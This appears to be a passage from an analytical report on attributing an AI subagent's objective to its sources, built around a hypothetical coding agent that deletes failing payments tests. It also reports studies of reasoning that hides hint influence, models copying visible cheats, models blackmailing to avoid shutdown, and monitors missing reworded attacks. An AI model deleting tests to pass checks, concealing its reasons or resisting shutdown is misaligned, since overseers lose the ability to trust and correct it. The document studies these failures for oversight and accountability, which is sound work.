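The sentence adds 38 points when there is no cheat to copy and only 15 when there is one, so the effects of the sentence and the cheat partly overlap. The deadline and the cost rule, by contrast, have little effect unless both are present. In both cases, how much a text contributes depends on what else is in the context.

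### Results that hold only for one set of agents

People who study variation often avoid the problem by asking about a population. We can calculate how much of the variation in height is associated with genetic differences, even if we may be unable to say how much of one man's height came from his genes. Lewontin objects that such a result describes only the population studied.

In the invented figures, for example, deadlines change the removal rate by 75 points at a company that puts the cost rule in every prompt, but by only 5 points at a company that never uses it. Even if both companies ran the same model on the same tests, their engineers would reach opposite conclusions about how much deadlines matter. Holding one cause fixed can even increase the variation. If a company that rarely used the cost rule added it to every prompt, its agents' prompts would become more alike, but their behavior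 would vary more because deadlines would now have a large effect.

*Diversity and its causes*, a 2022 review of Lewontin's work, asks which mixture of genes and environments a researcher should treat as standard: an even spread, one chosen to suit the research, or the one history produced. Anyone who averages an agent's behaviour over many prompts has to make the same choice about the mixture of prompts.

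One cause may also affect exposure to another. Lewontin gives the example of animals whose genes make them sensitive to heat and who therefore look for cooler places. Something similar may have happened in real incidents with groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a shared message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and they may have been receptive to its messages because these helped justify what they were doing. Comparing agents that read the board with agents that did not would therefore exaggerate its influence. An experimenter would have to randomly assign which agents read it, as Vaid did with planted cheats.

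Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction" instead, which is the full table of what each genotype produces in each environment. For agents, the equivalent is a table of what each model does with each version of the context. This table contains everything the divisions of 0.80 were meant to summarise, and it does not depend on an averaging rule.

### Shares relative to a baseline

Lewontin's claim that quantities are impossible for a single event is too strong, according to Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (ANOVA is the analysis of variance, the statistical method that Lewontin criticised). Northcott agrees that the method is a poor measure of causes but proposes another:

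strength of cause C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a baseline that the investigator chooses, and W is the fixed background. If E is the chance of removal and the cost rule is part of the background, the deadline has a strength of 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 relative to no deadline. Without the cost rule, its strength is 0.05. Both numbers are correct because they measure the deadline's effect against different backgrounds.

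Northcott also explains why people find it senseless to credit one plant's height to its breed or its fertiliser. They tend to imagine the plant with no genes or no environment. Either way there would be no plant, so each cause gets credit for the entire height. With a more ordinary baseline, such as a different breed or a cheaper fertiliser, the two causes can have different strengths even for a single plant.

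This reply allows quantities to be assigned to causes, but it does not give a unique way to divide an effect among them, since Northcott holds that every apportionment varies with the baseline. It also shows that interaction is only part of the problem. In Northcott's fictional farm, the effects of breed and fertiliser add up, so neither affects how well the other works. One possible change of fertiliser raises the average height by 7.5 units, and one possible change of breed raises it by 2.5. A smaller change of fertiliser adds 3 units, while a larger change of breed adds 5. Which matters more therefore depends on which changes the farmer is choosing between.

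Philosophers also disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, says that it does not, but that several causes can contribute to different extents to a joint effect, and he uses probabilities to analyse those contributions. Sartorio also rejects degrees of causation in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, as part of a debate about whether civilians' small contributions to an unjust war affect their liability to attack. Someone who follows Kaiserman could still put numbers on the contributions of the deadline and the cost rule, but those numbers would depend on one of several proposed analyses, so they would not show which division is right.

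### Weights can be swapped but not removed

An experimenter can delete a deadline or replace a line in a guide with a harmless one, but there is no comparable way to remove the influence of a model's weights. Without weights, there is no model to process the context, and with random weights the output would be gibberish. Northcott makes the same point about temperature, which can be higher or lower but not absent. So we can't say how much of an objective came from the model's dispositions without naming another model to compare it with.

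Vaid's figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time. Its dispositions account for all 86 points when it is compared with Opus 5.5, but only 28 when it is compared with Terra. With no cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated less often than Terra (9% against 17%), though with 78 agents in each condition, the difference could be chance. If it is real, replacing GPT-4.1 with Terra makes cheating more likely when no cheat is in view and less likely when one is, so which model is more disposed to cheat depends on the context. Lewontin drew several such cases, in which the lines for two genotypes cross as the temperature changes.

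A developer could also measure what a particular stage of training contributed by comparing the model with a saved copy from before that stage. This would narrow a vague question about dispositions to a specific one, such as whether training on coding tests made the payments subagent more likely to delete tests, though the result would still depend on the prompt.

Weights therefore always interact with texts, at least in the sense that a text's effect depends on which model processes it. Whether two particular texts interact has to be tested by experiment. If the removal rate were 0.05 with neither text, 0.25 with the deadline alone, 0.45 with the cost rule alone, and 0.65 with both, the deadline would add 0.20 and the cost rule 0.40, whichever was added first. Each text's share of the effect would then be definite for that model and that pair of texts, with "no deadline" and "no cost rule"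 as the baselines.

### Why this objective and not another

Naming a source does not always require dividing up an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes theories on which a causal claim includes an alternative to the effect. On these theories, Adam's hunger caused him to eat an apple rather than toss it aside, but did not cause him to eat the apple rather than a pear.

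Questions about the payments subagent can be separated in the same way. A single text, the orchestrator's message, explains why it worked on the payments tests rather than the login tests, because the message named the payments tests. The deadline and the cost rule had nothing to do with that choice. On the invented figures, the deadline and the cost rule together explain why it removed the tests rather than repairing the code. If it removed tests that were merely flaky but left those that failed every time, the guide is the likely reason, and the team could check by changing the line in the guide.

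Whether something counts as a cause also depends on what it is compared with. The two doses of medicine, for example, caused a recovery only when compared with no doses. Different parts of one message can affect different outcomes. Asking the subagent to make the tests "pass", rather than to investigate them, may have led it to remove tests. Asking for the "payments" tests, rather than the login tests, may have affected only which tests it removed.

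Asking a contrastive question sometimes lets us name one source where a general question does not. But the answer to the question about removal and repair still included two causes, and their shares are no better defined than before.

Another reason to single out a cause is its specificity, which the philosopher James Woodward uses to mean how closely the state of an effect follows the state of its cause. A subagent needs a running server to have any objective, but the server does not determine which one. Different messages lead to different objectives, so the message can determine which objective the subagent has. A cause that determines an objective's content seems to be a better answer to where that content came from than one that only makes it possible.

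Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, use information theory to quantify this idea as the amount of information that interventions on the cause carry about the effect. Suppose an orchestrator sends one of four tasks equally often, and the subagent always adopts the matching objective. The message then carries 2 bits, the most that four equally likely objectives allow. A deadline that is present or absent can carry at most 1 bit. On the invented figures, if half the runs have a deadline and all have the cost rule, the deadline carries roughly 0.46 bits of information about whether the subagent removes the tests. Without the cost rule, it carries less than 0.01 bits.

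This number depends on how often each state of the cause occurs, and Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined until someone specifies those probabilities. If we use the probabilities of actual runs and the orchestrator sends the same six words every evening, the message carries 0 bits, however much a different message would have changed the outcome. If we instead treat every task it could have sent as equally likely, the message may be the most specific cause in the system. An investigator can therefore use Woodward's idea to single out the message only after deciding which other messages to consider. Even then, the idea applies only to the parts of the objective that the message fixes. "Make the failing payments tests pass" narrows the work to those tests but leaves removal and repair equally open.

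The origin is easiest to identify when text is copied. Suppose the orchestrator names an unusual file, and the same file name appears in the subagent's plan. If changing the name in the message always changes the name in the plan, the message is the source of that wording, even though the subagent also needed weights that make it follow instructions. However, this does not explain why the subagent set out to delete the file when it might have refused or asked a question first.

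A lack of copied words doesn't rule out influence either. In the experiment where Vaid first showed agents a working cheat, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for matching text between the example and an agent's submission could have missed the influence.

### Unknown, plural, or without a fixed share

"We can't say where the objective came from" can mean three different things, and they call for different responses.

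The objective may have a definite source that the team does not know. For example, the subagent may have taken its objective only from the guide, but the software did not record whether it opened the guide. A fuller log or more replays might identify the source, although the team will be unable to answer some questions if the provider has withdrawn the model.

The sources may be plural. On the invented figures with a deadline and a cost rule, removals occur in 85% of runs, and taking away either text reduces this to 10%. By the same arithmetic as before, each text was a but-for cause in at least 88% of the removals:

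(0.85 − 0.10) / 0.85 ≈ 0.88

Both texts were necessary in at least 76% of the removals, because each could have been unnecessary in at most 12%. A team that learns this has found two origins, and withdrawing either text would probably have saved the tests.

Alternatively, there may be no fact about how much of the objective each text supplied. The team could know all four chances exactly, and know that both texts were necessary on that particular evening, and still have no basis for saying that the deadline supplied half of the objective. Further runs cannot help, because nothing about the system's behaviour remains to be discovered. To assign shares, the team would have to choose a baseline and a rule for dividing the objective, and two teams can choose differently without disagreeing about the agent.

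These situations can occur separately. In the example where the effects of the deadline and the cost rule add up, there is more than one source, but each source's contribution is definite once the baselines are set. An unknown source may turn out to be a single text. A lack of fixed shares doesn't make either text's influence doubtful. Without the cost rule, the removal rate would fall from 85% to 10%, so it would be a mistake to tell the operator that the rule's role is "indeterminate".

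A precise percentage can hide all this. Dividing the averaged 0.40 by 0.85 gives 47% for the deadline, 47% for the cost rule and 6% for everything else, which looks like a measurement. The four chances in the table take up hardly more space and show the operator that the cost rule is nearly harmless when nobody has set a deadline.

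## When the objective comes from an agent's own inference

Nobody told the payments subagent that the failing tests were flaky. Even if it worked that out for itself, the lineage suggests that the objective came from a chain that began with the user and ended with the subagent.

The causal model gives little support to either description. Apart from sampling noise, everything the subagent's reasoning depends on comes from outside it. But the orchestrator's message also depends on earlier things, and changing either the message or the reasoning could have saved the tests. If a source had to have no earlier causes, only the exogenous variables would qualify, and they are exogenous only because the modeller stopped tracing causes there. The weights, for example, came from training, and the deadline presumably came from the user's customers. A more useful question is which influences passed through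 the reasoning and how strong they were.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of one variable on another is how much the second changes when someone sets the first to a new value and lets the variables in between respond. The direct effect is how much the second changes when someone holds those variables fixed instead.

With the invented figures used earlier, adding a deadline to a system with the cost rule has a total effect of 0.75 on the chance of removal. The direct effect is 0, because the subagent never reads the deadline. If an experimenter gave the subagent the same message with and without a deadline, the chance of removal would not change. The deadline is still a cause, but it affects removal only through the message.

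Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured the separate effects of history and written reasoning on the actions of an agent that archives log files and must not touch locked ones. They built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model Qwen3-8B reason about each history before acting. It moved the file in 45 of the 114 unlocked histories and in none of the locked ones. They then gave each locked history the reasoning the model had written for its unlocked counterpart, and the model moved the locked file in 43 of the 114. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the model's action in at most two pairs. Nearly all of the lock's effect on the action therefore passed through the written reasoning.

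Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning more than the facts stated there. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results on these pairs. But when the lock had changed since the history first mentioned it, swapping the reasoning had little effect on that model. Both models are small, and each test covered a single decision.

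If the payments subagent works like Qwen3-8B, the guide could have a large total effect on the subagent's objective but almost no direct effect. Deleting the guide's line would then show the guide's influence only if the subagent also redid its reasoning.

The same distinction applies within a single piece of reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to 10 mathematics problems by a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They estimated a sentence's total effect by comparing the final answers of 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those of continuations that replaced it with one of different meaning. They estimated its direct effect on each later sentence by blocking the model's attention to the original sentence and measuring how the probabilities of the later words changed. The two methods agreed only weakly, with an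 average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is noise, but some is expected because only the first method includes influence that passes through the sentences in between.

Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger total effects than sentences in which it calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, incorrectly, until it began converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence, which led to the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would have hidden the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Similarly, the payments subagent's decision to check whether the tests were flaky could have mattered more than its later conclusion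 that they were.

### A chain of causes may not add up to a cause

An investigator might try to establish influence one link at a time. If the user's words changed the orchestrator's message, and the message changed the subagent's objective, it seems to follow that the user's words helped cause the objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the philosopher David Lewis defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event is a but-for cause of the next. This definition supports the investigator's inference because it makes causation transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

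In Ned Hall's counterexample, a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on unharmed. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have walked on without ducking. But it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused him to walk on, since it was the only thing that threatened to stop him.

Delegation can have the same structure. Suppose the subagent would remove the tests if it received only the usual six words. This time the user adds "please don't lose any tests", and the orchestrator forwards the request. The request also leads the orchestrator to check the project's rules, so it adds a note that the guide allows contributors to remove flaky tests. The subagent reads both and removes the tests.

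```
note     =  user's line
removal  =  (no user's line) or note
```

The note would not have existed without the user's request to keep the tests. With the request but no note, the subagent would have kept them. Replays would confirm both dependences, and an investigator who combined them would conclude that the request was a cause of the tests' removal. But the subagent would also have removed the tests without the request. None of the Halpern-Pearl definitions counts the request as a cause, because without it the tests are removed whatever the note contains.

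Lewis accepted the surprising verdict that a request to keep the tests can be a cause of their removal. He thought people who reject it confuse what a kind of event generally does with what it did on one occasion. Requests to keep tests generally protect them, but this one produced the note that led to their removal. His answer is reasonable for someone who wants the full history of that evening, since the request explains why the note existed. But Lewis relied on transitivity to handle preemption, and the Halpern-Pearl definitions handle preemption without it. Someone who wants to know whether the request contributed to the removal should therefore test the whole path by deleting the request and restarting the orchestrator.

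Other chains fail because the first event affects one feature of the middle event, while the last event depends on a different feature. In an example by Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, and the flame then ignites something nearby. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the ignition depended on there being a flame rather than none. Similarly, the cost rule may have caused the orchestrator's message to be short rather than long, and the message caused the subagent to work on the payments tests rather than do nothing. It doesn't follow that the cost rule caused the subagent to work on those tests.

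The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation illustrates another problem with a two-bulb lamp. Filipa sets a switch to the right-hand bulb, and Phoebe turns on the power. If both bulbs work, Filipa affects how the room is lit but not whether it is lit. If the left-hand bulb is broken, her choice does seem to be a cause of the light, even though the same events occur between the switch and the right-hand bulb in both cases.

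When an orchestrator chooses one of two subagents and that subagent removes the tests, whether the choice caused the removal depends on what the other subagent would have done. If the other would also have removed them, the choice determined only which subagent did it. If the other runs on a different model that would have repaired the code, the choice was a cause of the removal. The trace could be identical in both cases because the other subagent never ran.

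### When a later act displaces an earlier cause

The law often treats a person's decision differently from a natural event, and *Causation in the Law* (Hart and Honoré, 1959) gives voluntary human acts a special place among causes. A later voluntary act, called a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act), can relieve someone of responsibility for harm that their earlier act helped to cause. For example, if Anne spills petrol and Bob deliberately throws a cigarette into it, the law no longer treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire.

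The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists seven conditions for a later human actor to break the chain of causation in Anglo-American law. The right-hand column applies them to the payments subagent, treating the orchestrator and the people behind it as the earlier actors.

| The later actor must | The payments subagent |
|---|---|
| Act after the earlier actor | It did |
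| Do something causally significant for the harm | It deleted the tests |
| Have a motive that the earlier actor did not supply | It was carrying out the task it received |
| Be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm | It may have meant to remove the tests without meaning any harm |
| Act of its own will, and not in sleep or shock, for example | It is unclear what this would mean for software |
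| Be free of threats, natural necessity and the pressure of legal duty | Nobody threatened it, but its training inclined it to comply |
| Be a responsible agent, unlike a small child | The law does not treat it as one |

One could argue for extending the rule to software agents because the subagent had read the guide, could have asked a question, and inferred an aim that nobody had given it. In these respects it resembles Bob more than the petrol. The argument would be stronger if the orchestrator had told the subagent to keep every test, because the removal would then depend less on a motive that the orchestrator supplied.

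The argument against treating a subagent's inference as breaking the causal chain rests mainly on the conditions on motive and responsibility. Honoré writes in an earlier entry for the same encyclopedia, *Causation in the Law*, that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible, although it recognises animals, vehicles and fires as causes of harm. If a subagent's inference displaced everyone before it, responsibility would pass to something that cannot bear it. Honoré also describes liability that doesn't depend on having caused the harm oneself, as when an employer bears the risk of wrongs that employees commit at work. A legislature could make companies bear the risk of their agents' inferences in the same way, without deciding whether an inference breaks the chain.

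The present conditions therefore count against treating the payments subagent as an intervening actor. Even if a court did treat it as one, that decision would concern responsibility and would not change the facts about influence, such as whether a different message would have saved the tests. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that this part of the inquiry begins only after factual causation is proved, and that it is an evaluative judgment often guided by common sense and policy.

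### Having a reason and acting on it

Honoré also argues that advice can contribute to a decision even if nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. We may know only that the reasons the person took into account were together enough to lead to the decision. For the payments subagent, even which reasons it took into account is unclear. It wrote that the guide allowed it to remove the tests, but replays might show that it would have removed them without the guide's line.

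In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. On this view, the guide's permission was the subagent's reason for removing the tests only if it helped cause the removal.

Replays that delete the line do not settle this, because they would give the same result in two different situations. In the first, the subagent decided on removal because of its dispositions and then cited the guide as a justification, so the citation gives the wrong reason. In the second, the guide led the subagent to the decision, but its dispositions would have produced the same decision without the line. The citation is then accurate, and the line is a preempting cause. A plan for removal written before the subagent opened the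 guide would favour the first explanation, but if it read the guide at the start, there may be no such evidence.

Something can also cause an action without being the reason for it. In a 1973 essay, *Freedom to Act*, Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused him to let go and would have given him a reason to, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call such a route from reason to action a deviant causal chain.

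A passage in a subagent's context can permit an action and also cause it, without the permission being the cause. Suppose a guide's passage about flaky tests permits removing them, but is so long that the software has to shorten the context and cuts an instruction to keep every test. The subagent then removes the tests. The passage caused the removal through its length. Deleting it would save the tests, which would make the passage look like the subagent's reason. Replacing it with neutral text of the same length would leave the removals unchanged, which would show that its meaning didn't cause them. Davidson doubted that anyone could define in general the right way for a reason to cause an action, but experimenters can still test for particular wrong ways, such as this one.

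Philosophers who study knowledge ask a similar question about which of a person's reasons a belief is based on. According to causal accounts, a belief is based on the reasons that produce or sustain it. The philosopher Marshall Swain proposed a broader account that also includes a reason that would have produced the belief if the actual cause had been missing.

Suppose the subagent believed it could remove the tests because of its training, but the guide would have convinced it if the training had not. Swain's account counts the belief as based on the guide, while a causal account does not. The two accounts can disagree even when everyone agrees on what the subagent would have done in each situation. An engineer can use the connection that Swain's broader account identifies, because it implies that retraining the model would not prevent the removals while the line stayed in the guide.

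The subagent's belief and its action may also have different causes. If replacing the line with a placebo stops the subagent from writing that removal is allowed, but the subagent still removes the tests just as often, then the line contributed to the statement but not to the removal.

### Whether stated reasons reveal real influences

An explanation can omit something that influenced an action or cite something that did not. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists four requirements for a faithful explanation: completeness, soundness, causal relevance and causal dependence. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

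Most experiments test whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

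Training the Claude model on harder mathematics and coding problems helped at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models chose those answers in over 99% of cases but, in most test settings, mentioned the hint in under 2%. The researchers acknowledged that their questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that models might be less able to hide an influence on harder tasks.

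These rates also depend on the measuring method and on where an investigator looks. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 pieces of reasoning from 12 open-weight models in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share that acknowledged the hint was 74.4%, 82.6% or 69.7%, depending on the classifier. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models that followed a misleading hint mentioned it in their reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. A trace that stores only a subagent's final report would therefore lose many of the acknowledgements.

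A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a model. Giving models more room to reason raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Even unmentioned hints could affect a model's answer through its written reasoning.

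Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, showed how this happens. They took 40 questions on which a hint had made one model more likely to choose a wrong answer, and for each they picked reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, added the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had evidently affected many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. If the guide influenced the payments subagent in this way, searching the subagent's reasoning for mentions of the guide would find nothing.

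Citing a reason that had little influence is closer to the problem of the subagent and the guide. Macar and colleagues also studied a test in which models blackmail someone who is about to shut them down. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until that idea no longer appeared, the distribution of outcomes shifted by only 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure where 0 means no change. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The sentences about survival seem to have been justifications more than causes, although a concern for survival could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

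Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a simpler case when they asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced this to 4 responses out of 30. The show's popularity had not changed, so it could not explain the difference. An explanation that cites the guide could likewise be plausible but incomplete.

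Asking a model afterwards why it acted may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues gave other models a transcript and asked them to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the original model's behaviour. Adding the original model's explanation did not improve their predictions. Training the model to explain itself helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

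Models are more reliable about what they are going to do than about why. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared their reasoning, their stated decisions and their moves. The move differed from the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Most of the inconsistency was between the reasoning and the decision. If this holds for coding agents, "I will remove these tests" is good evidence of what the payments subagent will do next, but a replay is still needed to check the stated reason, "because the guide allows it".

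## What a claim about an objective's provenance can mean

An engineer who says the payments subagent's objective "came from the user" could mean that the user's request appears earlier in the log, that the request caused the objective, or that the user should be held responsible for the deleted tests. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. People use "provenance" for at least seven such claims.

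| Claim | True if | Evidence needed | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log records the message before the task | The log has an entry for both, and the message's entry comes first | The log, and grounds for trusting that nobody altered it | That the task's wording derives from the message |
| The task's wording derives from the message | Whoever wrote the task copied, paraphrased or built on the message | Matching text and a route by which the writer read it, or re-runs in which a changed message changes the wording | That anyone authorised the task |
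| A delegation authorised the task | The policy in force let that agent assign that task, on behalf of someone entitled to delegate it | A record of the delegation, and the policy as it stood at the time | That the message caused the objective |
| The message was an actual cause of the objective | It meets a stated definition of actual causation, in a stated model and against a stated alternative | Replays that change the message and any possible backups | That it contributed a particular share |
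| The message contributed a stated share | A stated rule gives that number, for stated contributors and baselines | Outcome rates for every combination the rule uses | That its sender deserves that share of the blame |
| The agent adopted the objective for the reason the message gave | The message's content led the agent to the objective in the way a reason does, and not through a side effect such as its length | Replays with neutral text of the same length, with the agent's reasoning both redone and held fixed | That the agent had permission |
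| A person or organisation must answer for the objective's results | A law, a contract or a company rule assigns the results to them | The rule, and the facts that bring it into play | That they caused the objective |

Evidence about wording can survive the loss of the log. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) slightly shift each agent's word choices according to a secret key, so that an auditor who holds the keys can tell from the finished text which agent wrote which passage. Because the auditor's score depends only on the words and the key, a passage copied word for word should keep the original agent's mark, while a paraphrase would carry the mark of the agent that rephrased it. The method also produces a graph of whose passages follow whose, but Nian and colleagues caution that this need not match who sent messages to whom.

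Authorisation is easy to overstate. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the word only for permission under an explicit policy, which may itself be a bad policy. They also point out that a company can allow each step of a job but forbid the sequence. For example, someone may have permission to draft a payment instruction and to approve payments, but not to do both in one workflow.

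An instruction from another agent doesn't prove permission either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the "confused deputy", an agent that holds a permission and uses it at the request of an agent that lacks it. The report recommends checking authority again at every privileged action. It also distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from who authorised that agent. An investigator can establish the first but not the second, for instance if several people's agents act through one shared account.

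### Seven answers about one request

Suppose the message in the payments case is the user's request, including its deadline. Suppose too that the deadline and the cost rule together raise the chance of removal from 5% to 85%, as in the invented figures given earlier.

| Claim about the payments run | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The log records the request before the subagent's task | True | The order of entries in the user's session |
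| The task's wording derives from the request | Very probably true of "payments tests" and "pass". The deadline left no words in the task | The two texts, and the orchestrator's having read the request |
| The user's delegation authorised the task | True of getting the tests to pass, if the user may assign work on this repository. Removing tests that aren't flaky is a separate matter | The delegation record and the company's policy |
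| The deadline was an actual cause of the objective | Probably true. The chance that it was a but-for cause is at least 88% | Re-runs of the whole system with and without the deadline |
| The deadline contributed half of the joint effect | True under the Shapley value, which gives it 0.40 of the 0.80. A rule that adds the deadline first gives it 0.05 | The same re-runs, and a choice of rule |
| The subagent adopted the objective because there was a deadline to meet | False | The subagent never read the deadline |
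| The company that runs the system must answer for the deleted tests | Depends on its contract with the user and on the law | The contract and the law, which no replay can supply |

So the deadline was probably a cause of the objective but not the subagent's reason for it. If an incident report states only that "the objective originated with the user", readers have to guess which of the seven rows its author checked.

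### What a signed chain of delegations proves

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records for chains of agents in US government systems. Before delegating, an agent must apply to a central service, which is ordinary software and not a language model. If the request passes, the service signs a token that names both agents and states the subtask, the permitted actions, the policies that apply and an expiry time. The token also contains a hash, a short code computed from the previous token that changes if that token is edited. An auditor can follow the hashes from an action back to the user who began the chain.

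If the service works correctly and nobody has stolen its key, the chain proves which delegations authorised an action and that nobody has edited them since. It also proves that no agent passed on more authority than it had, because the service rejects any token that permits actions its parent token doesn't. Patil checked 2.7 million states of a formal model of the design and found no violation. But the prototype uses the same secret key to sign and to verify, so an outside investigator has to trust whoever holds the key.

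The service also compares each subtask with the user's original goal. It first looks for suspicious keywords, then has a small language model judge whether the subtask contradicts the goal. The service ignores a contradiction if the subtask contains harmless words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones. Fine-tuning the small model on 190 examples raised the share of malicious subtasks it caught from 1.7% to 88.3%. But the comparison alone missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks. Further checks on the agents' actions and outputs made up for this, and the full system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark without blocking any of the 366 harmless requests. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges building the attacks so that at least one check could catch each of them.

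The payments task would almost certainly pass the comparison, because the user and the orchestrator asked for the same result and both left the method open. Patil gives eight government examples with the same ambiguity, including "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility", which could start a fair review or a discriminatory one. The comparison covers assigned tasks, but the subagent formed its objective only after receiving its task.

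A token also wouldn't record the guide, because the guide entered the subagent's context without any delegation. Patil lists a related open problem, influence between chains without a formal delegation step. One of the paper's motivating questions also remains unanswered, namely at which step a chain of agents misread a lab result before recommending that someone be denied benefits. The tokens record permissions and subtasks, and the output check tests the type of an agent's output, so neither would catch a misread result of a permitted type.

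SentinelAgent therefore supports claims about order and authority. It can also show that two texts have compatible wording, but this could be true even if neither derived from the other. It does not test what caused the objective.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Microsoft, comes closer to the objective by checking each agent's behaviour against a profile of its purpose, built from company policy, the agent's role and its configuration. This standard is stricter than permission, since an agent may use a tool it has access to for something outside its job. Copty and colleagues write that a malicious instruction in a document leads to "intent drift" only if it influences what the agent does. However, their formal definition contains no term for influence and covers only whether some behaviour breaks the profile. If the profile forbade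 deleting tests, the method could correctly flag the payments subagent without establishing whether the guide, the message or the model's dispositions had led it to delete them.

### Provenance across the life cycle

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that do cover causation. They would document, from design through to use, which party built or maintains each component of an agent system. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

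```
contribution = Pr[harm | the run]
             − Pr[harm | the run with the party's decisions removed or neutralised]
```

They call this a "theoretical anchor" rather than something anyone observes directly. It is a but-for test stated in probabilities, so it can understate a cause's contribution when a backup cause could have had the same effect. In the invented replay experiment, if one company were responsible for the message and another for the guide, their contributions would be 0.07 and 0.04 respectively, although the two texts together changed the probability of the objective by 0.48.

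Hu and colleagues then turn contributions into responsibility. A party's responsibility must be proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Whatever remains falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, and everything must add up to 1. These conditions don't determine the shares, because the institutions' part is defined as the remainder. If both companies could have foreseen the removals, all of these divisions qualify:

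| Contributions multiplied by | Message's company | Guide's company | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 9.09 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |

The full proposal stores responsibility in a "tensor", here a three-dimensional table indexed by party, harm and kind of responsibility, such as standards, regulation or professional practice. A weighted sum over the kinds gives each party one number. People choose the weights, preferably before deployment, and Hu and colleagues argue that this makes value judgments visible and open to dispute. That is an advantage over hiding them in a formula, but the resulting number is still partly a causal finding and partly a statement of priorities. If a regulator changed only the weights, a company's responsibility could rise without any new discovery about the run.

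In the paper's experiments, which address a narrower question, Hu and colleagues trained monitors to read unfinished traces from four benchmarks and predict whether the run was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance, so some patterns in a trace tend to come before failure. They call this causal signal, but they did not remove or change any party's part in a run, so the experiments do not estimate the contribution defined above.

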